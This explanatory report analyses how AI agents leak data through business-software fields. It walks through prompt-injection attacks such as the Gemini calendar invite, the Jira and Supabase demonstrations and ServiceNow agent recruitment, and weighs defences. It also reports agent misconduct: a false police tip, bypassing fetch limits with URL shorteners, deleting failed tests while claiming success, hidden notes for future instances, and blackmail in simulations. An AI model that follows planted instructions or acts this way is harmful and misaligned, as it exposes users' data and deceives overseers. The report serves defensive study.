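*Log-To-Leak* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly a malicious description can steer an agent. The paper assumed that a user had connected an agent to an attacker's MCP server alongside a legitimate one, and that the agent could call the attacker's tools without separate approval. The description told the agent to finish each task normally and then make one extra call to one of the attacker's tools. The tests covered four models and five legitimate servers, including those for GitHub and PayPal. In the 18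 combinations of model and server where the tools worked properly, the agent made the extra call in 63% to 100% of runs.

These rates are far higher than the few per cent that Khodayari and colleagues found for instructions on web pages. One likely reason is that a tool description is supposed to contain instructions for the model, so an extra step looks less out of place there than on a web page. However, someone at the company has to enable the malicious server before the attack can work. In 16 of the 18 combinations, the rate at which agents completed their real tasks changed by less than seven percentage points, so a user who checked only whether the work was done would probably not have noticed the attack. Automatic screening also did poorly, with one detector of planted instructions flagging about 86% of harmless descriptions.

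### What a human reviewer can catch

Having a person check the text before the agent acts on it would have failed in the Azure DevOps case. A reviewer could have read every word on the page, found an ordinary description and let the agent proceed, and the agent would still have read the hidden comment.

Reading the agent's summary afterwards is no safer, since the planted text can include instructions to leave things out. A model may also miss problems without any such instruction. In another part of their experiment, Raval and colleagues fed the electricity program false demand readings for ten steps, and none of the models' 30 explanations mentioned anything odd. The error was less than 1% of the grid's capacity, so a person might have missed it too. But an operator who read only the explanations would have had no reason to check the readings. *Azure DevOps Model Context Protocol (MCP)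 Server*, guidance from the UK's environment department, Defra, warns that users may accept invented requirements or code changes from the AI without enough scrutiny.

Reviewers are more likely to catch an attack if they approve the agent's actions. A request to run a pipeline in the payments project is strange during a code review, whatever the description said. The Sentry case is harder, because installing software is a normal way to fix an error, and a developer who believes Sentry recommended it may well approve it.

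Some reviews also start automatically, so a hidden instruction can take effect before a person has looked at anything. Agents are likely to read more pull requests because Microsoft announced the general release of its own AI code reviewer for Azure DevOps on 19 November.

### Cleaning the text, or showing all of it

*Normalising* text means converting it to a standard form before the agent reads it. Software can delete HTML comments, text hidden by formatting, and invisible characters. Deleting comments would have stopped Manifold's attack, and the agent would have lost little useful information, because authors don't write those comments for reviewers.

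Software has to remove white text before it converts an email to plain text, because the conversion discards text color. It also has to check for comments again after any later step that decodes encoded characters, because decoding can turn a disguised comment that passed the first check into a real one.

Unicode's standard forms of normalisation solve a different problem. NFKC, for example, turns variants such as extra-wide letters into ordinary ones but leaves most invisible characters in place. Deleting every invisible character would damage legitimate text, because Persian uses one to keep certain letters from joining and many emoji need one to combine their parts. So companies should choose which characters to remove, and keep the original string so that an investigator can see what the software deleted.

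Normalising does not remove an instruction written in visible text. Tenet's false advice and Blue41's transfer description would both pass through unchanged. For metadata, Raval and colleagues suggest, but did not test, limiting the length of the text or replacing it with a fixed list of values. A fixed list should work well for a source label, because it leaves no room for a sentence. A length limit is weaker, since an attacker can split the text over several records, as Positive Security did.

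The alternative is to show reviewers exactly what the model receives. This would expose HTML comments and white text, but invisible characters would stay invisible unless the display replaced them with visible codes. The amount of text is a bigger obstacle, because reviewers are unlikely to read hundreds of raw ticket comments, plus the customer's metadata and every tool description. An agent also chooses what to fetch as it works, so a reviewer cannot see all of its input in advance.

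Showing people all the text that an agent reads is most practical when the text rarely changes. A company can have someone read each tool description once, store the approved version and block the tool if the description changes. For tickets and pull requests, software could show reviewers only the passages that the agent would receive but the page does not display. Most records would have no such passages, so reviewers would have time to read the few that did appear.

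## How an agent can be made to send data out through a field

In Manifold's attack on Azure DevOps, the agent posted a confidential wiki page as a comment on the attacker's own pull request. The attacker didn't need a server to receive the stolen text, because it appeared on a page they could already open. Many business records can be used the same way. If an agent can read private data and write in a field that an outsider reads, planted text can lead it to copy the data into that field.

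### Three conditions

An agent can leak data to an outsider in this way if it has access to private data, reads text that outsiders can write, and can send information out. Willison (2025), in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. Without access to private data, the agent has nothing to leak, and if it reads only text written by trusted staff, it will not encounter an outsider's instructions.

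Companies can easily overlook the third condition, a way to send data out, because an ordinary write-back meets it without contacting a new address. The agent makes a tool call to the company's own calendar or help desk, which the company has approved. The text stays inside that service, but more people can now read it. The attacker collects it later by opening the ticket or the calendar, as any customer or guest would. A company can block an email to an unknown address, or a request to an attacker's server like the image link in ForcedLeak, by limiting which addresses its systems may contact, but that limit doesn't stop a write-back to an approved service.

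A firewall would therefore record normal traffic to Google or Atlassian. To find out whether an agent meets the third condition, a company has to list the fields the agent can write to and check who can read each one.

### Gemini and the free Saturday

In January 2026 the security firm Miggo described an attack of this kind on Gemini, Google's AI assistant, which can read a user's Google Calendar. The researchers sent the target an invitation with instructions in the event's description. According to Android Authority, the instructions took effect only when the user asked something like "Am I free on Saturday?"

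To answer, Gemini loaded the user's events, including the one from the attacker, and followed the planted instructions. It summarised the user's meetings on a particular day, including private ones, and created a new calendar event with the summary in its description. The instructions also supplied a harmless reply for the user, "it's a free time slot", according to Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026). This plausible answer gave the user no reason to look further, although they could have found the new event in their own calendar.

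SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* reports that the attacker could read the new event, but SiliconANGLE (2026) says this was true in some enterprise configurations. Google Calendar shows an event's description to its guests and to anyone with whom the owner shares full event details. Many companies let all staff see each other's calendars, so a dishonest colleague, or an outsider using a colleague's stolen account, could read the summary. A complete outsider would need to be a guest of the new event. Where colleagues can see only whether someone is busy, they could not read the summary.

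The attack also got around the setting that marks a meeting as private. This setting hides an event's details from colleagues who can see the rest of the calendar, but it doesn't carry over when an assistant copies those details into another event. Gemini had permission to read the private meetings, because it was working for their owner, and to create events, so neither step broke an access rule.

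A user might also ask for either step. Miggo told SecurityWeek that the planted text was "plausible as a user request", and SiliconANGLE reports that it evaded defences meant to detect malicious prompts. A filter would have had to identify that the request came from the sender of an invitation and not from the user. Google confirmed the vulnerability and fixed it.

### A ticket that returns other people's data

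Jira Service Management is Atlassian's help-desk software. Customers submit tickets through a web portal and support engineers answer them. In May 2025 Atlassian launched an MCP server that lets AI agents summarise and reply to tickets. A month later the network security company Cato Networks showed how an outsider could misuse it.

Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025), in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, describe the demonstration, in which the attacker submitted a ticket containing planted instructions. A support engineer then used Claude Sonnet, connected through the MCP server, to process the ticket. The agent fetched internal data that the attacker had no right to see and wrote it into the ticket. The attacker never had access to the MCP server.

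Atlassian had advertised the server as keeping data "within permissioned boundaries", a phrase Willison quotes in his comments on the attack. Strictly speaking, the agent did stay within those boundaries, because it had inherited the engineer's permissions to read the internal data and to reply to the customer. The company relied on the engineer's judgement not to paste internal data into a reply, and no permission setting enforced that restriction.

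Cato also found many Atlassian service portals with a simple Google search. As with the exposed Sentry organisations, the search doesn't show how many of these companies let an agent process what outsiders submit.

Waizel and colleagues describe a second attack, which they did not carry out. A criminal takes over the email account of a company's business partner and submits a request for a product improvement. Text planted in the request makes the agent add a comment to every open Jira issue, with a link to a fake documentation page. An employee clicks the link the next day and picks up malware. The agent's comments go to staff, so a company that checks only replies to customers would miss them. Staff also have good reason to trust a comment that a colleague's account posted in their own system.

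Cato recommends blocking, or at least raising an alert on, any remote MCP call that creates, adds or edits something. It sells a product that can enforce such a rule. Blocking every write would work, but it would remove much of the reason for connecting an agent to a help desk. Willison suggests a narrower rule, under which a person must confirm any reply that an attacker might see, but the agent can still write internal notes freely. The reviewer's job would be fairly easy, since another customer's details in a draft reply are easier to spot than a dangerous command in a list of repair steps. However, this rule wouldn't stop the comments in Cato's second attack if the software treats them as internal.

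Willison wrote on 19 June 2025 that he did not know whether Atlassian had responded with a fix. He also doubted that the company could do much, because he considers any MCP server that combines the three conditions "insecure by design".

### The Supabase demonstration and the company's reply

Supabase provides databases for apps, many of them built with AI tools by people who have no security team. In mid-2025 the security company General Analysis published a demonstration in which a developer used Cursor, an AI coding tool, to look at support tickets in a Supabase database, including one that contained planted instructions.

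Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* explains that the agent issued two database commands. The first read every row of a private table of integration tokens, which are credentials for connecting to other services. The second wrote those rows into the ticket's conversation. The attacker refreshed the page and read the tokens in what looked like a message from support.

The database had *row-level security*, a set of rules that can limit each user to their own rows. Pomerium, which sells access controls, says these rules were irrelevant because the agent connected with a special account that is exempt from them. Supabase objects in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that its MCP server does not "bypass" row-level security, but accepts that the server had higher privileges in this case. The two companies therefore disagree mainly about the word "bypass". The rules still applied to the attacker's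 account, but the attacker got around them by having the developer's agent read the data.

A Supabase engineer replied on Hacker News in July that the company had begun to recommend read-only access in its documentation and had wrapped database results in text discouraging the model from following commands inside them. In the company's tests, the published attacks then stopped working, even on weaker models such as Claude Haiku 3.5. The engineer still described these measures as mitigations and prompt injection as an unsolved problem. He also complained that General Analysis had not followed Supabase's disclosure process or answered its messages.

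By September Supabase was more pessimistic. It wrote that the warnings and its experiments with models that detect dangerous content had reduced the risk but not eliminated it. Its main advice was never to connect an agent to production data, the live data of real customers. It added that there had been no reported case of a customer losing data through MCP. This is only slightly reassuring, because a company whose agent has copied tokens into a ticket may never find out.

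Read-only access would have blocked the second command in this demonstration, so the tokens would not have reached the ticket. The protection disappears if the agent has another tool that can write, such as one for sending email or posting comments. Supabase says prompt injection remains its main concern even in read-only mode.

Some developers who replied on Hacker News suggested changing the design. One proposed that one model read the tickets and a separate one query the database, with ordinary code between them to enforce the rules. Supabase recommends a similar design, CaMeL, to companies that control the whole system. Another commenter argued that whenever an agent reads text from a user, it should keep only the permissions that it and the user share. After reading a user's ticket, for example, the agent could look up only that user's orders.

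The shrinking rule would have stopped both the Jira and the Supabase attacks. It would also interfere with legitimate work, since a developer investigating a customer's complaint often needs to look at tables the customer can't see. The commenter who proposed the rule expected it to be very hard to get right.

### Closing one exit at a time

Capsule Security's PipeLeak and ShareLeak, published in April 2026, met the same three conditions, but the data left by email. Salesforce first called the email route a matter of configuration. Claw Times, relying on VentureBeat's reporting, says Salesforce has since "remediated the specific scenario described" and turned on human confirmation by default for agents' email actions. The new default addresses Capsule's strongest complaint, which was about the defaults.

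Claw Times also reports that Microsoft's patch for Copilot Studio, released on 15 January after Capsule reported the flaw on 24 November, did not fully prevent data from leaving. This is doubtful, because STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) lists an official fix. Claw Times may have confused the patch with the safety mechanism that flagged Capsule's original attack but still let the data out. STAR Labs also lists Microsoft's status for the flaw as "Not Exploited", which supports the view that ShareLeak was a demonstration and not an attack on real customers.

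In September 2026, researchers at the security company Zenity published a third way to extract data from Agentforce, again starting from the Web-to-Lead form. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that this attack, SalesBleed, used the Domain Name System (DNS), which computers consult to find the server behind a web address. Looking up an address reveals it to whoever runs the domain, so an attacker can receive a company name or a deal size as part of a made-up address, even if no page loads. Salesforce's list of trusted web addresses, introduced after ForcedLeak, did not prevent this. Zenity reported the problem in June, and Salesforce completed a fix on 18 August.

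Within a year, researchers had taken data out of Agentforce by image link, email and DNS. Each method involves an unfamiliar address that a security team could notice. Writing data back to a customer's ticket involves no such address, so it may become more attractive to attackers as companies block the other methods.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973) described a version of this problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. He asked how a customer could run someone else's program on confidential data and be sure that it did not pass the data to the program's owner. He observed that a leak is harder to detect than bad work, because bad work leaves wrong results as evidence, while a leak usually leaves no sign. Gemini's reply about the free time slot fits this description well.

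Lampson divided the possible leaks into three kinds. A *storage channel* is a place where the program can write and someone else can later read, such as a file. A *legitimate channel* is an output the program must send to do its job. A *covert channel* is something nobody intended for communication. For example, a program could alternate between heavy computation and idling, and another program on the same computer could read the pattern from the changes in speed.

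Lampson's example of a legitimate channel was the bill. A program's owner has to receive a copy of the bill to get paid, and the program could hide information in it. If the owner ignores the last two digits of the amount, their 100 possible values let each bill carry log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, a little less than one letter of ordinary computer text. Lampson thought that a strict format could reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits per bill, but that eliminating it would take much more drastic measures.

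The event that Gemini created was a storage channel. A reply on a support ticket is more like the bill in Lampson's example, because the customer has to receive it. Neither is covert in Lampson's sense, although people in security often use that term for any hidden leak. A company can close a storage channel that the task doesn't need, such as event creation when an assistant only has to say whether Saturday is free. It has to keep the reply channel open to answer its customers.

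For channels that must stay open, Lampson proposed *masking*, in which the customer determines what the program puts into them. He compared this to a purchase order, where the buyer works out the price from the seller's published rates and the seller can accept or refuse. A help desk could similarly have the agent choose among 16 fixed replies. Each choice would carry at most four bits, too few to hold a customer list. But the agent also could not answer the unusual questions that companies bought it to handle.

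According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply to Lampson that a system could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that covert channels were harder to close. For storage channels, he relied on a military computing rule that a program that can read secret data may not write anywhere that people without clearance can read.

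That rule would have stopped the Gemini, Jira and Supabase attacks. But Lipner's optimism doesn't apply to customer service, because a support agent has to read a private record and tell the record's owner part of what it contains. The software would have to track whose data each sentence of the reply includes, and a language model mixes its sources as it writes.

Lampson also required that a confined program keep nothing between uses, because it could otherwise collect data and hand it over later. Business agents often break this rule. For example, visitor notes in Zendesk's chat product remain after the conversation in which an agent wrote them. Lampson suspected the program's owner, but here the attacker could be anyone who can get text in front of the agent, which is usually a much larger group.

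### How many fields a customer list needs

Lampson's less demanding alternative for covert channels was to accept some leakage and limit its rate. A company might hope to do the same with fields by capping their length or the number of records an agent can write. A list of 100 customers, with 50 characters for each customer's name and email address combined, contains 5,000 characters. The number of records needed to hold it is 5,000 divided by the field's maximum length, rounded up. The last column of the table is based on a limit of ten records a day.

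| Field | Characters per record | Records needed | Days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment reference (SEPA) | 140 | 36 | 4 |
| Payment description (New Payments Platform) | 280 | 18 | 2 |
| Calendar description (Google) | About 8,192 | 1 | 1 |
| Lead description (Salesforce) | 42,000 | 1 | 1 |

An attacker who wants the parts in order could have the agent number them. With three characters for the number, the list needs 37 SEPA references or 19 of the longer Australian ones. Compression reduces the number of references. If it halves the list to 2,500 bytes, or 20,000 bits, and the agent writes the result in a 64-character alphabet that SEPA allows, each character carries six bits and each reference carries 840. The list then fits in about 24 references. At one cent per transfer, sending the details of all 100 customers would cost the victim 24 cents.

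The agent would need permission to make payments, which many banking assistants lack, and two or three dozen tiny transfers to one account would look odd. Short fields therefore give some protection against bulk theft, mainly because the agent has to use them repeatedly. A daily limit doesn't help with long fields, because the whole list fits in the first record. A Salesforce lead description has room for eight copies. But the person who filled in a lead form usually can't read the record afterwards, so data can get out through that field only if a customer portal or another program displays it.

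Limits on length and rate work best together, and the company has to apply them to the total the agent writes across all records. If it only limits each ticket to 500 characters, an attacker can open ten tickets and get a longer list out in pieces.

A length limit that leaves room for a useful sentence won't stop an agent from sending out small secrets or summaries. Three access tokens of 40 characters fit into one SEPA reference, and one token may be worth more than the customer list because it gives access to another system. A model can also shorten the data it sends. Miggo's attack took a summary of the meetings, and a rival might need only the name of a takeover target and a date.

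### Hackers already use these fields

Attackers had used fields in business software to pass messages before anyone showed that an agent could fill them. Google reported in May 2025 that a hacking group it links to China had controlled malware through Google Calendar. The hackers put encrypted commands in the descriptions of calendar events. The malware, running on a victim's computer, checked the calendar, carried out the commands and wrote the results into other events.

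Microsoft described a similar program, SesameOp, in November 2025. It used OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building AI assistants, and read some of its signals from the description field of assistants stored there. The hackers used the service for storage and did not need its language models.

In both cases the victim's computer exchanged data with a well-known company's servers, so the traffic attracted less suspicion than a connection to an unknown address would have. The hackers first had to get malware onto the computer and give the malware access to an account. An AI agent at a help desk already has an account and reads what strangers send.

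These programs also sent and received information through fields, and a support ticket would allow the same. Cato's attacker planted instructions and received data only once. An attacker who read that data could add a comment with new instructions, and the agent might carry those out too the next time an engineer asked it about the ticket.

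## What agents write without an attacker, and what they pass to one another

An agent can leak confidential data even when nobody is attacking it. When asked to write a report or answer a customer, it may include material the readers are not supposed to see. Agents also leave notes in business records for other agents or for their own later use. These notes can carry a mistake, or an attacker's instruction, into systems that its source could not reach.

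### Board papers in a public report

In November 2026 Cyberhaven, which sells data security software, published a test of agents on an ordinary marketing task, writing and publishing a report on six months of product performance. The internal documents they could read included confidential board papers and customer data. Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) reports that confidential information became public in 87 of 100 runs. Sometimes the agent published a whole file, and sometimes it copied details from a confidential document into its own text.

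商傳媒's *資安研究曝 AI Agent 執勤漏洞 近九成測試恐洩露機密* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, lists the models as DeepSeek, Claude, Kimi K3, Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-6.1. The three open-weight models, which anyone can download, leaked in 57 of their 60 runs and published entire confidential files in 16 of them. That leaves Claude and GPT-6.1 with leaks in 30 of their combined 40 runs, or 75%.

The agents often recognised during the task that the material was confidential, and published it anyway. It is unclear whether they had been told to keep it confidential. According to 商傳媒, the prompts explicitly asked for confidentiality, while Business Quarter mentions only that the documents were identified as confidential. Ignoring a direct instruction would be a worse failure than misjudging which figures from a confidential document are safe to publish, since a person might also make that mistake.

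Asking the user for permission gave little protection. Cyberhaven had programmed the simulated user to answer any such request by telling the agent to use its own judgement, so the test doesn't show whether a clear "no" would have stopped the agents. In 69 of the 87 leaks, however, the agent never raised the relevant material with the user, and in 54 it published before the user had replied. A company therefore can't rely on an agent to ask about the right things. An approval step would be more reliable if separate software triggered it before anything became public and showed the approver the actual text.

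Software classified the results, and people checked 29 of the runs. They found that confidential information had become public in all 29 and agreed with the software's classification in 26. The main weakness is that Cyberhaven tested only one task at one simulated company. The task made leaks likely because the agent had to decide which internal figures the public could see. A support agent answering a question about a delivery has less opportunity to make this mistake.

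Cyberhaven also has a commercial interest in the result, because on 5 November it launched Agentic Data Security, a product for companies that use agents (Cyberhaven, 2026). The test did not include this product, so the result is not evidence that the product would have prevented the leaks.

Agents may also behave differently in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared OpenAI's safety evaluations with similar decisions in real use. In both settings, agents on long tasks met warnings, restrictions or obstacles and had to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the wrong purpose for the test made it do much worse. A Cyberhaven agent that thought the exercise was a test of report writing might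 therefore have been less careful than it would be at a real company. This is a reason to doubt the exact figure of 87%, but not to dismiss the problem.

### Leaks in other tests and in real use

Other researchers have found lower rates on different tasks. AI Accelerator Institute's *Is your most capable AI agent also your biggest data leak* describes a test of seven models in realistic office scenarios. Between 15.8% and 50.9% of results violated privacy, depending on the model. Models that were better at the tasks also violated privacy more often. This makes sense, since an agent that gathers and uses more material will write a fuller answer and is more likely to include something it should have left out. But most of these models are old, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

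A more recent benchmark from UKP Lab, a research group in Germany, suggests that an agent can be both useful and careful. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, did well on both counts. GPT-5.4 also leaked relatively little, but mainly because it refused 41.9% of the requests. A company that looks only at leak rates could therefore choose an agent that does much less of the work.

Government testers have begun to study these leaks separately from attacks. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), from the AI safety institutes of Korea and Singapore, tested agents on 12 realistic tasks in which the user's request was harmless. The tasks in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* include handling refunds and managing a partly public blog and code repository. Both tasks require the agent to read private records and then write something for outsiders.

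Leaks of this kind have also happened in real use. Corvin (2026) reports in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* that coding agents put more than 13,000 images in public code repositories, exposing customer records and unreleased features. Text scanners would miss a customer's name in a screenshot unless they could also read images.

*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes another case, in which an AI coding assistant exposed live passwords for production systems and access tokens for human resources software during a routine code review. The assistant could not find its configuration file, so it collected all the environment variables on the computer. These are settings that programs read when they run, and developers often keep passwords in them. The assistant had repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions.

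A developer who cannot find a file might also look through the computer's settings, but would be less likely to copy every password into a work record. Once a password is in an agent's context, it can end up in a review comment, a summary or a log. The assistant later admitted that it had leaked secrets. The admission is useful as a report of what happened but is weak evidence of why, because a model can write a plausible explanation of its behaviour even if it is false.

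It is hard to say how common such cases are. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, but these include damage of any kind, not just leaks. The count also comes from a company that sells data-loss prevention software, and nobody knows how many agents ran without incident over the same period.

### A false tip in a murder case

Agents can also put false information into other organisations' fields. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted an invented witness statement about an unsolved murder through a police web form. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company did not name the organisations, but the Philadelphia police confirmed that the form was theirs.

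Anthropic had told a Claude model to think of example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about a killing and had a form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the submission, in which the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area" and asked the police to get in touch. The page didn't describe the perpetrator, but the model took the street name from it, which made the statement more believable.

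The instructions told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. Someone writing such a list would probably think of damage to a website, not a false statement to detectives. The effect of submitting a form depends on who reads it, so a list of forbidden actions is likely to leave gaps. It would have been safer to let the model fill in forms but not submit them.

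The tip did not reach detectives. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that it went into police records, but the email announcing it went to spam. Associated Press' *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) also reports that a spam filter stopped it. This was lucky, because a spam filter cannot check whether a witness exists, and it might also have stopped a genuine tip in similar words.

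The submission was in Anthropic's own test logs, but neither its staff nor its monitoring picked it out until 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic notified the government agencies involved in its cases, briefed the White House and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

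Besides the tip, the report describes incidents in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. With a URL shortener, an ordinary text box can defeat a restriction, because the agent enters a long address and receives a short one that no longer shows where it leads.

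Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less severe than the break-ins during cybersecurity tests that it had disclosed earlier. That seems right for the tip, but only because nobody acted on it. The task was artificial but the form and the murder were real, so the case falls between a test and deployment.

A similar case involved Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model that the startup Trajectory Labs was testing. According to 商傳媒, an agent running on the model was trying to answer a mathematics problem that did not exist, and sent more than 36,000 API requests to the research organisation Epoch AI in three hours. It also tried to inject database commands and posed as a member of Epoch's staff. No attacker had instructed the agent, but Epoch would have had good reason to treat its messages as an attack.

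### How one agent's note becomes another's input

Companies increasingly use several agents with separate jobs, and a shared record is an easy way to connect them. For example, a support agent writes an internal note on a ticket, and a billing agent later reads the ticket to decide what the customer owes. Neither agent needs to be told about the other. The billing agent's software fetches the ticket and puts the note into the agent's context, as it would with a note written by a person.

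Suppose a support agent receives the kettle email with the false claim about refunds. It cannot issue refunds, so it summarises the request in an internal note: "Customer is entitled to refunds on all past orders." The billing agent, which can issue refunds, then reads the note in a field that customers cannot write to. The note appears under the name of the company's own software, with no sign that the claim came from the customer. A filter that checks only customers' messages would not check the note.

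The support agent could have caused this confusion without obeying any instruction, just by leaving out the words "the customer says". A person who writes a careless summary can cause the same confusion, but a colleague can ask them what they meant, and is more likely than an agent to question a refund of two years of orders.

Agents can also call on each other directly. ServiceNow sells software that large companies use for IT support and other internal requests, and its Now Assist agents can find other agents and pass work to them. In November 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni showed how an attacker with few permissions could exploit this by planting an instruction in a ticket field. When an employee with more permissions asks a harmless agent to process the ticket, the instruction leads that agent to recruit a more powerful one, which can read or change other records,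 copy data or send email.

The attack needs both agents because the harmless one cannot do the damage alone and the attacker cannot start the powerful one. As in the Jira attack, the agents normally run with the permissions of the employee who asked them for help. If that employee is an administrator, a ticket from even the most junior member of staff can cause the agents to act with an administrator's permissions. AppOmni called this second-order prompt injection and found that it worked even when ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on.

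ServiceNow replied that the agents were behaving as intended, and updated its documentation to explain the settings. AppOmni agreed that the behaviour resulted from the default configuration, in which new agents joined the same team and could discover one another, rather than from a bug in the AI. Customers could change this if they knew it mattered. AppOmni sells security for business software and so has an interest in finding risky defaults, but ServiceNow's reply confirms the behaviour.

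AppOmni recommended that companies put agents with different duties in separate teams and require human supervision for powerful ones. Separate teams would keep an agent from recruiting one with different duties, and most companies would lose little, because an agent that sorts tickets rarely needs help from one that can edit any record. But an instruction could still pass between teams through notes. If the sorting agent writes it into a ticket, an agent from another team can pick it up when an employee asks about that ticket the next day.

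Agents may also give one another secrets without any such trick. *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports on a study by AE Studio, an AI research company, in which coding agents stuck on a task shared secret keys when other agents offered to help. Telling the agents that failure would lead to their replacement doubled how often they ran untrusted scripts. The study deliberately put cheap models under pressure, so stronger ones may do better. An offer of help is normal in a shared task list, so a filter would be unlikely to stop it.

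### Notes for later runs

A language model does not remember earlier sessions unless its software supplies a record of them. Developers therefore let agents keep notes, such as a file in a code project or a memory field on a customer's record. The software adds these notes to the model's context at the start of the next session. The notes let an agent continue a long task and can keep it from repeating mistakes. The assistant that read entire configuration files over ten sessions might have stopped after the first if it had noted not to do it again.

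Notes can also preserve an agent's mistakes. An agent that locates a missing password may save it to avoid searching again, and everyone who can open the notes can then read it. In the refund example, the support agent might write its misunderstanding into the customer's profile, where every later agent would find it, even after staff had closed the original ticket.

An attacker benefits from this too, since an instruction that reaches the notes needs to succeed only once. The later session that reads it may involve a different user and a task with more permissions. Deleting the original email or ticket does not remove the copy in the notes, so a company cleaning up after an attack has to search those as well. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists poisoned memory among four ways researchers broke agents within about ten days in July.

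Lampson's requirement that a confined program keep nothing between uses would solve this, but the agent would lose everything it had learned. A less drastic option is to keep separate notes for each customer and delete them when the task ends. A bad note could still mislead the agent for the rest of a task, but it would not affect the agent's work for other customers.

### Do agents hide messages on purpose?

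The leaks described so far look like poor judgement. An agent leaving a hidden message, by contrast, would be writing for another agent or a later session while trying to keep people from noticing. A strange note in a record is not enough to show this, because its author might have used an abbreviation or copied damaged text. Investigators need other evidence of intent, such as the agent's reasoning or a pattern of behaviour that depends on whether anyone is watching.

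Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes the best-known example. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found cases in which it left hidden notes for future instances of itself, tried to write self-spreading malware, and fabricated legal documents, all to undermine its developers' intentions. Apollo thought these attempts would probably not have worked in practice, but it advised Anthropic not to deploy that version.

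Anthropic did not release this version. The company blamed much of the behaviour on the model being too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever set up the conversation, and said that later training had largely fixed the problem. In most of its tests, Apollo told the model to pursue some goal at all costs. The notes therefore show that a model can use this method when its instructions push it towards extreme behaviour, but they are poor evidence that a help-desk agent will do so while handling refunds.

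In *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (2025), Zolkowski and colleagues tested whether models could conceal short messages in ordinary-looking text. Under normal conditions, a monitoring model detected the messages. The models had some success when they had an unmonitored place to work and could agree on a code beforehand. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may need less help. A free-text field that nobody reads could serve as the unmonitored place. It also makes a code less necessary, because two agents can exchange plain English there, which is easier than writing in code.

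Newer tests have produced other kinds of concealment. Irregular's *Emergent cyber behavior when AI agents become offensive threat actors* cites Anthropic's 2025 finding that agents built on 16 leading models could blackmail people or assist corporate espionage in simulations. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but its newer case studies include agents that altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript. In some of them, the model acted against the user's instructions, for example to protect another model. Altering a record is the most relevant case here, because it misleads any agent or employee who relies on that record. Anthropic presents these cases as examples for building further tests and safeguards, so they don't show how often agents do this at work.

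Records of real use are more informative about what agents write without an attacker. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public dataset and some from Transluce, the research lab where the study was done. About 2% of the sessions, or roughly 170, contained a severe case of evading monitoring, and about the same share contained a severe case of misrepresenting success. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that it had converted the tests. In others, agents falsely claimed that review agents had approved their work, or reasoned that they should not disable tests and then quietly did so.

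The false approvals matter most for shared fields. If a release agent accepts the word "approved" in a comment, another agent can get unreviewed code released by writing that word. A company can prevent this by having the release agent check the approval setting, which only a reviewer can change, instead of the comment. The agents in the published examples concealed things mostly to make their own work look finished, and the examples do not show them sending coded messages to one another.

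Anthropic found much lower rates in its monitoring. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, it found clear dishonesty in fewer than two in a million completions (0.0002%), unauthorised data transfers at a similarly low rate, and no long-term strategic deception. A completion is a single model response, and a coding session can contain hundreds, so the rate per session would be higher. But even with 1,000 completions per session, dishonesty would affect at most 0.2% of sessions, a tenth of Zhang's figure. The remaining gap could come from different models, different definitions or cases that Anthropic's monitoring missed.

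In the four break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the models were doing something seriously wrong and had a reason to hide it. Anthropic found that each incident involved a single instance of Claude, which did not try to coordinate with other agents or conceal evidence of its actions. Four cases are too few to rule out such behaviour, and Anthropic was judging its own models.

Tests of newer models are becoming harder to interpret because the models more often recognise them as tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of its audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may hide things in ordinary work, but Hsu and Arnesen's results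 suggest that some models behave better in ordinary work than in tests. Anthropic has given little indication of which effect is larger for Mythos 5.2, so a test in which the model leaves no hidden notes is only moderately reassuring.

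## What data-loss prevention scans and what it misses

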